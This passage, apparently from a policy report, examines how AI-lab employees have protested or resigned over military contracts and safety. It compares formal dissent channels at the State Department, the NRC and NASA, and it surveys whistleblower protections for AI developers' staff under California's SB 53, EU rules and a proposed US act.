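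Those resignations came before Google's decision, while thousands of petition signers still worked there, so the resignations could act as a warning that more people would leave. Nobody can separate their effect from that of the petition or the bad press. Google was also giving up very little revenue from Maven itself, and it said it lacked some of the government certifications the cloud contract required.

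The victory lasted a few years. Carpenter (2021) reported in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* that Google was seeking Pentagon work again. In February 2025 the company removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

About 600 Google employees signed a letter against the 2026 agreement when news of it leaked, and the total later reached around a thousand, but management did not give way. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), the reporter Beatrice Nolan gives several reasons why staff had lost leverage. Layoffs had weakened them, and Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said that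 Google had afterwards shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. If she is right, managers learned from the 2018 protest how to make the next one harder. Some employees didn't know that a letter existed.

The protest might also have been weaker partly because some of the people who cared most about military work had left in 2018. But so few resigned then that the layoffs and the lost mailing lists probably mattered more.

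### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Alex Turner spent months trying to stop the 2026 agreement before he resigned. At first, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after its officers killed at least two people in January. In late February, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to lift its limits on military use, and Turner began trying to keep Google from accepting such terms.

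He reasoned that Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers, but not the loss of a few people it couldn't replace. He also expected a large coalition of senior staff to be fragile. If the company offered some of them $15 million each to stay, the others would stop trusting one another and give up. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support autonomous weapons.

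Turner began by posting in an internal discussion channel. One message drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he wrote privately to people who had reacted. About 250 colleagues then signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Turner also helped persuade Dean to sign a court brief in support of Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon. *The New York Times* reported that the Google signatures and memories of the 2018 protests added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. The campaign may therefore have slowed the negotiations.

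Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead a review body for government contracts. It would have seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud division, and could delay a contract by ten days at most. Managers could overrule it but would have to disclose doing so to the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner contacted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who referred the proposal to two senior policy managers. Their junior colleagues liked it but told Turner that an answer would take months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. In late April he learned from a Signal group that Google had signed.

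This is only Turner's account, but in it he did nearly everything that advocates of staying recommend. He did not talk to journalists during the campaign, worked through allies, offered a compromise and asked the people with authority. He later regretted one of his compromises, limiting the petition's request for protection from surveillance to Americans.

He had a lot of sympathy behind him but no visible threat. Turner thinks a threat to leave would have won at least some binding terms, so he guesses that Dean never made one. That inference is shaky. Dean may have pressed his case in private and lost. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing similar terms, so giving in to staff could have cost Google far more than one contract. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, and thinks Google should then have walked away.

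Turner left on 9 June. Dean announced on 5 August that he was leaving, the same day as several other senior researchers, and nothing public links his departure to the contract. If he objected to the contract, he left more than three months too late to use the leverage Turner had wanted him to use.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that people should stop believing in the value of a seat at the table. Hassabis had told his biographer that he wanted such a seat to help decide safety questions when they came up. Turner asks what the seat produced, given that Google's final terms contained no binding limits. Turner acknowledges, however, that Google stopped bidding for a separate drone contract after an ethics review. Insiders seem to have more influence over contracts whose harmful use is obvious than over a general agreement that leaves the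 uses open.

### A letter without a threat

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet or threaten to leave.

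Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have disliked publicity, but that is a large share for a request that their bosses supported.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimates that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff signed the letter. These figures are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. At OpenAI, about 350 people had signed by the first evening, half as many as had threatened to quit in 2023, although the company had grown more than tenfold. The comparison doesn't support the idea that OpenAI's staff would threaten a mass exit over safety, though a crisis that might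 destroy their employer would naturally get more signatures than a request to Washington.

The letter's careful wording probably attracted more signatures but made it less forceful. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, called the wording "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. Thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the signatories were right to leave it that way, because it allowed people with different fears to support the same request.

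Addressing the government also made sense. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing down together but each fears doing so alone. If the staff of one developer forced it to slow down, its rivals would gain. Staff at several developers could in principle make the same threat jointly, but nobody has yet organised such an effort.

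| Case | Who took part | Threat to leave? | Decision still open? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands signed, about a dozen resigned | Implied by the resignations | Yes, the renewal | Google did not renew |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Yes, with jobs waiting | Yes, the board could reverse it | Altman returned |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | About 1,000 signed, very few resigned | None visible | Yes, until late April | Google signed |
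| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,100 at several companies | No | No specific decision | Two companies endorsed it |

### Should worried people work at AI developers?

Safety researchers disagree about whether people who fear advanced AI should work for the companies building it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, makes a qualified case for doing so in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It argues that insiders have access to stronger models and more computing power, and that some of the most important safety jobs exist only at these companies. But it says most jobs there mainly speed up AI development, which leaves less time to make it safe. It also warns that pay and colleagues' opinions may keep people in a job after they should have left.

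Some employees argue that quitting is pointless because the company would just hire someone else. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, since the companies struggle to hire good people and the replacement would probably be less able. If so, losing a safety researcher may make the company worse at safety, while losing someone who makes models more capable may slow it down slightly. Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger leads alignment research, so someone who shares their view of the danger could think they both chose correctly.

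Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, considers a harder case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a reckless company in which only ten employees take seriously the risk of AI turning against its makers. They have little political capital, so they can adopt only safety measures that need few resources and don't annoy their colleagues, such as monitoring how the company's own models behave. He thinks they could still reduce the danger substantially, writing that "ten is much better than zero". Other safety researchers doubt that ten typical people would achieve much, because almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder. One of them thought the group might get 0.3 percent of the company's computing power, a tenth of what Shlegeris had assumed, but could still do useful work.

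Opponents think the whole approach is mistaken. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no developer has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. A researcher who did find something important might also be legally barred from taking it to anyone else. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues in part that safety advocates who recommend jobs at these companies lend their approval to a race they ought to condemn.

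The two sides disagree mainly about how much a careful minority can change from inside a company, and Turner's campaign is only one test of that. A company that refused to limit a military contract might still accept better monitoring of its models, which costs less and offends no powerful customer. Shlegeris's argument depends only on concessions of that kind. Turner's experience is stronger evidence against staying in the hope of stopping a major decision later.

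Employees may also have less time to use their influence than they think. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of AI developers that their rare influence "may disappear soon". A Google DeepMind researcher similarly told Beatrice Nolan that automation was reducing the number of staff and making internal protest harder. A threat to resign depends on the company needing the people who make it. If AI takes over more of their work each year, employees who save their influence for a later decision may have lost most of it by then.

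## Do formal dissent channels work better?

A dissent channel lets employees get an answer without threatening to leave. The US State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA have each run one for two decades or more. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 comparison by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, points out that the State Department's channel is meant to make sure leaders hear about a disagreement, while the NRC and NASA have to settle it.

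| | State Department | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | US citizens on the department's own staff | Employees and contractors | Any individual, whatever their rank |
| Who must answer | The Secretary's policy planning staff | A senior manager, usually after a panel has reported | Managers at successively higher levels |
| Time allowed | 30 to 60 working days | 11 to 21 business days since March 2026, previously 135 | No fixed limit |
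| Recorded use | Almost 9 messages a year, 1972–2017 | Just over 3 cases a year, 2010–18 | No central record |

A full count of the decisions that changed as a result doesn't seem to exist for any of the three.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its dissent channel in 1971 and 1972, during the Vietnam War. More than 50 diplomats had signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and when the letter leaked, President Nixon demanded that the department fire them. *The State Department Dissent Channel* (Berndt and Holzer) recounts that the department kept them on. But the department also wanted future arguments to stay private. William Macomber, one of the officials behind the channel, said of dissent, "we want to keep it in the house."

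State Department employees can use the Dissent Channel to send a message about foreign policy to the policy planning staff, who pass it to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. The staff have two working days to acknowledge the message and up to 60 to give a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017). Under the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, ambassadors must protect users from "any penalty, reprisal, or recrimination", and the department's inspector general investigates complaints.

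The reply doesn't have to engage with the argument, and several former diplomats told POGO that it may simply repeat the existing policy. One of them, Joseph Cassidy, challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq and couldn't recall getting a formal reply. He later heard informally that his message had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

Most messages are secret, so outsiders can judge only a small and probably unusual sample. From that sample, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the channel may rarely affect policy. The channel's one apparent success was a leaked message about Bosnia, which some people credit with helping bring about the 1995 peace agreement. That seems to overstate the message's effect, since much larger events occurred between the message and the agreement.

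Berndt and Holzer are more positive. They write that messages often feed into policy reviews, alter the timing of a decision or affect how leaders think about the same problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, so she had read messages that its critics couldn't, but she also had reason to think well of it. Outsiders can partly check one case, a 2013 message from the diplomat David Holmes, who complained that a special office for Afghanistan and Pakistan duplicated other officials' work. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the office, and the Trump administration closed it.

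An essay in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) is harsher, arguing that the channel succeeded because it changed so little and quelled dissent in a way the public could support. But the channel hasn't always contained dissent. In 2017 about 1,000 State Department employees signed a message opposing President Trump's first travel ban, and it leaked within days. The White House press secretary said that they "should either get with the program or they can go."

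The ban on reprisals has been weak in practice. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose her on a visa decision. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation the following year. Smith received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

Some staff still used the channel in 2025 to object to the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), their message prompted inquiries in Congress. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey by the diplomats' union AFSA, found that some members felt pressure to make even routine reports match Washington's political views. Diplomats who feel that pressure are unlikely to send a formal objection to the Secretary of State.

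### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinions

The NRC created its programme in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, or DPO, against any established technical, legal or policy position. The employee normally has to try to resolve the matter informally first. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can file through a surrogate.

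A panel of at least three people then reviews the case. Its members should come from outside the chain of command, and the NRC is supposed to pick one from a list provided by the person filing. Both sides agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report. A senior manager makes the decision and has to explain it in writing. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top career official or, in some cases, to its commissioners. The NRC (2023) forbids reprisals by managers or colleagues.

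Since 2006, staff have also had a quicker procedure for objecting to a draft before it becomes the agency's position. They used it almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018. An objection at that stage is easier for managers to accept because they haven't yet defended the decision in public.

Differing professional opinions (DPOs) sometimes lead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make changes. In the first two years after the programme's relaunch in 2004, the NRC accepted nine DPOs. It had closed two of them by the end of 2005 and made improvements as a result of both. In 2019 it rejected an employee's objection about reactor fuel, then clarified its policies when he appealed. A State Department dissenter who receives a reply without substance has no comparable appeal procedure.

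The effects on the people who file are less clear. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 filers who still worked at the agency, and nine responded. All nine said that managers had heard their views, seven thought the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. In a 2016 survey, however, every filer who responded reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. Both groups are very small, and the earlier survey left out anyone who had left the agency, perhaps unhappily. Both results could also be true, since a manager can publicly give a filer an award and still stop inviting them to meetings.

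Staff who haven't filed also worry about the consequences. In the agency-wide survey reported in 2014, 18 percent of staff worried that filing could harm their careers and another 46 percent weren't sure. One manager who filed a DPO wrote in 2017 that senior executives had compared DPOs to "nuclear bombs".

Cases were also slow, and most of those between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days, depending on the issue's importance to safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) explains that a screening tool now ranks each case and that reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Congress and the White House had pressed the agency to work faster.

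A quick answer is more useful if a decision is still open. But a difficult question about reactor safety may need more than four weeks, and the NRC tested the new process on only two cases, both objections to drafts. POGO had warned earlier that speeding up reviews could make them worse, and noted that most dissenters cared more about whether the process worked than about how long it took.

### NASA's dissent procedure after Columbia

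The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck a wing during launch, and managers had declined to get images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* lists *Columbia* among the cases in which dissent didn't reach the right decision-makers. Another was the 1986 launch of *Challenger*, which went ahead despite engineers' concerns that cold weather would make its booster seals fail.

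NASA now has a procedure called Formal Dissent. An engineer who can't support a decision takes the objection to a "technical authority", a specialist in engineering, safety or health. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their views of the risk and the points in dispute. A manager decides, and an engineer who still disagrees can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA. At least two cases have gone that far.

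The contested decision is normally put on hold, and a manager can go ahead only by formally accepting responsibility for the risk. This discourages managers from ignoring a dissenter, but does not let any one person stop a project.

The technical authorities also have some independence. The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident wanted them to have no responsibility for a programme's schedule or cost. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that NASA first tried a strict version of this and later loosened it, but kept the funding and reporting lines of its engineering and safety specialists separate from those of the projects they check. By contrast, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research in July 2026.

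Hyde and colleagues say formal dissent also helps managers. They say arguments often continue after a manager has accepted a technical risk because the people who disagree never file a formal dissent, which would force a resolution.

NASA doesn't collect its formal dissents in one place, so nobody can say how often engineers file them or how often they succeed. Two cases that a safety manager helped with took between four and seven months. NASA forbids retribution against dissenters but sets no specific penalty for it.

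### Why more complaints can be a good sign

The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *dissent in the foreign service* describes how diplomats sent a record number of dissent messages in 1977, under President Carter, who had encouraged them to speak up. Under President Reagan the number fell to five in one year, and many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. Few people would conclude that diplomats had stopped disagreeing with policy. (One prolific writer also accounts for part of the Carter peak.)

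In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the same pattern in companies. They used records of more than a million reports by employees of American listed companies, supplied by NAVEX Global, a firm that runs reporting hotlines. Companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total. An increase in reporting of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent lower settlements over three years.

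A company whose staff report more problems can have fewer of them, because the number of reports depends on both how many problems exist and what share of them staff report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company has 100 problems and its staff report 60 percent of them, while another has 200 and its staff report 10 percent. The first company receives 60 reports and the second receives 20. The first can fix those 60 problems before anyone sues, leaving 40, while the second is left with at least 180.

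Stubben and Welch's data can't show that reporting caused the fall in lawsuits. Good managers might both encourage reports and treat people well enough to avoid being sued. Companies that expect lawsuits might discourage written complaints, because these can prove in court that managers knew of a problem. Researchers could separate these explanations better if some companies introduced hotlines at random times, but companies choose when to buy one and how hard to promote it. In addition, most hotline reports concern personnel matters, such as harassment, rather than whether a product is dangerous.

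The study is still enough to show that a low number of complaints doesn't prove good conduct. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) reached the same view at the NRC, where interviewees agreed that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. If a developer announced that it had received no safety complaints from several hundred safety staff, outsiders would have a reason to worry.

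### What AI developers offer their staff

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Daniel Kokotajlo was among the signatories, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They made four demands of AI developers:

- Drop any agreement that bans criticism over risks, and don't punish critics by taking away money they have already earned.
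- Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let current and former staff raise such concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI has largely met the first demand for its former staff by withdrawing its exit agreements. The fourth demand is the most contentious, because it would let employees decide that the internal process had failed. A company could reasonably fear that anyone who lost an argument would publish its secrets. But without a provision like this, a company could suppress a serious warning by running a process that never reaches a conclusion. No developer is known to have accepted the fourth demand.

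OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its responsible scaling policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously and without retaliation, and that complaints about the official in charge could go to the board. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and direct staff to a helpline. As listed companies, Google's parent company and Meta must also give staff an anonymous way to report suspect accounting.

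Outside assessors have mostly criticised how little the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, found in its July 2025 AI Safety Index that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Another nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, ran a campaign asking the companies for their policies and for evidence that these worked, such as the number of reports received and their outcomes. That evidence would be more useful than the policies, because the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also have well-written rules against retaliation.

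Formal dissent channels are mainly procedures for reporting misconduct, so they don't suit most of the complaints that staff have made on leaving. Jan Leike's complaint about a shortage of computing power and David Robinson's objection to the pace of launches were disagreements with lawful decisions. Anthropic's procedure covers breaches of the company's safety policy, but only of promises the policy still contains. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so an employee who thought the company should pause could no longer report its failure to do so as a breach.

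An NRC-style procedure would have suited Alex Turner better. Under the NRC's new timetable for draft decisions, he would have had an answer to his proposal within about three weeks instead of months, around the time Google signed its Pentagon agreement. The answer might well have been no, but someone senior would have had to explain why.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law with whistleblower protections written for staff at developers of the most advanced AI models. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that the US Congress has not passed, would go further than either in some respects.

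| | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
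| To whom | Managers with authority over the matter, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators or Congress |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must send monthly updates to the person who filed a report and quarterly updates to their officers and directors. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Such lawsuits could make records public in the kind of dismissal dispute that outsiders have so far been unable to judge.

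In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. EU protection against retaliation for reporting such breaches began on 2 August 2026, so for about eight months people could use the tool without full legal protection. The protection also covers someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. How far it protects an engineer who works in San Francisco is less clear.

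The main gap in these laws is dangerous conduct that breaks no rule. The EU's protection depends on a breach. SB 53 covers some lawful conduct, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who thinks a company tests its models too hastily would struggle to show a "specific and substantial" danger of that size before anything had gone wrong.

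Few of the twelve people who have publicly left AI developers since 2024 would have gained much from SB 53. Jacob Coxon trained models and Caitlin Kalinowski ran hardware, so neither had a job it covers. Zoë Hitzig's worry about advertising had nothing to do with mass casualties. Robinson probably had a covered job, but the law would have protected a report to the attorney general, not an essay in *The Atlantic*. The law also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the bodies that staff can safely tell.

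The proposed federal act would cover more jobs and more kinds of danger, and would bar companies from making staff waive these rights. Its "substantial and specific danger" wording would still exclude most judgements about a company's culture. Some such limit is hard to avoid, because if the law protected every disagreement about risk, courts would have to decide how fast an AI developer should work.

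### Channels compared with resignation

A researcher can resign and publish a statement in a day, while formal dissent cases at the NRC and NASA have usually taken months. But people often resign only after the decision they oppose has been made, as Turner did, whereas a formal objection to a draft can reach managers while they can still change it.

Formal channels usually convey better information than public resignations, but to fewer people. Someone who files internally can attach test results and name the managers involved, which a confidentiality agreement would bar them from doing in public. Those who receive the filing can check its claims against the company's records. The public normally learns nothing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a partial exception because it lets people who file dissents ask it to publish their case files, with or without their names.

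Employees who file a dissent also usually lose less than those who resign. They keep their salaries and unvested shares, though the NRC's surveys suggest that they may lose invitations, good assignments and their managers' goodwill. These losses can last for years, while someone who leaves escapes them.

Nobody has to reply to a resignation. OpenAI answered Robinson in a few sentences. The NRC must give its dissenters reasons and, if they ask, consider an appeal. The State Department must reply to its dissenters but needn't address their arguments. The right to an answer seems to matter most when the dispute is technical and both sides want the same thing, such as a safe reactor. It helped diplomats much less when their leaders had already heard the objection and preferred the policy.

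A sceptic might say that channels work only because managers know the people using them could quit, but that possibility didn't make the State Department's Dissent Channel effective against the Iraq war. The department comes close to acknowledging the connection on its careers page, which tells applicants that they can dissent internally, and that anyone who can't defend official policy in public may consider options including "the option to resign". Three diplomats, Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown, used the channel to oppose the war and then resigned over it, but neither step changed the policy.

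Fear of resignations also does little to explain the NRC's technical cases, since losing one engineer would rarely trouble a large agency. Its managers have other reasons to take a DPO seriously. They must put their reasoning in writing, more senior officials can hear an appeal, and Congress can ask to see the file. In 2012 an NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, sent several congressional offices a report on the danger that a dam failure posed to a reactor. The agency's inspector general referred him for possible prosecution, but the prosecutor declined to bring a case, and he was still working at the NRC in 2020.

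Being able to leave may matter more than a formal channel to someone deciding whether to speak up. The effect of unemployment benefits on safety reports suggests that people speak up more freely when they could cope with losing their jobs. AI researchers with savings and other job offers are in a strong position by that standard, unless most of their wealth is in shares they can't yet sell.

A working channel would also make resignations easier to interpret. If Google DeepMind had been required to answer Turner in writing and keep a record, a court or legislator could ask to see what he had proposed and why managers turned it down.
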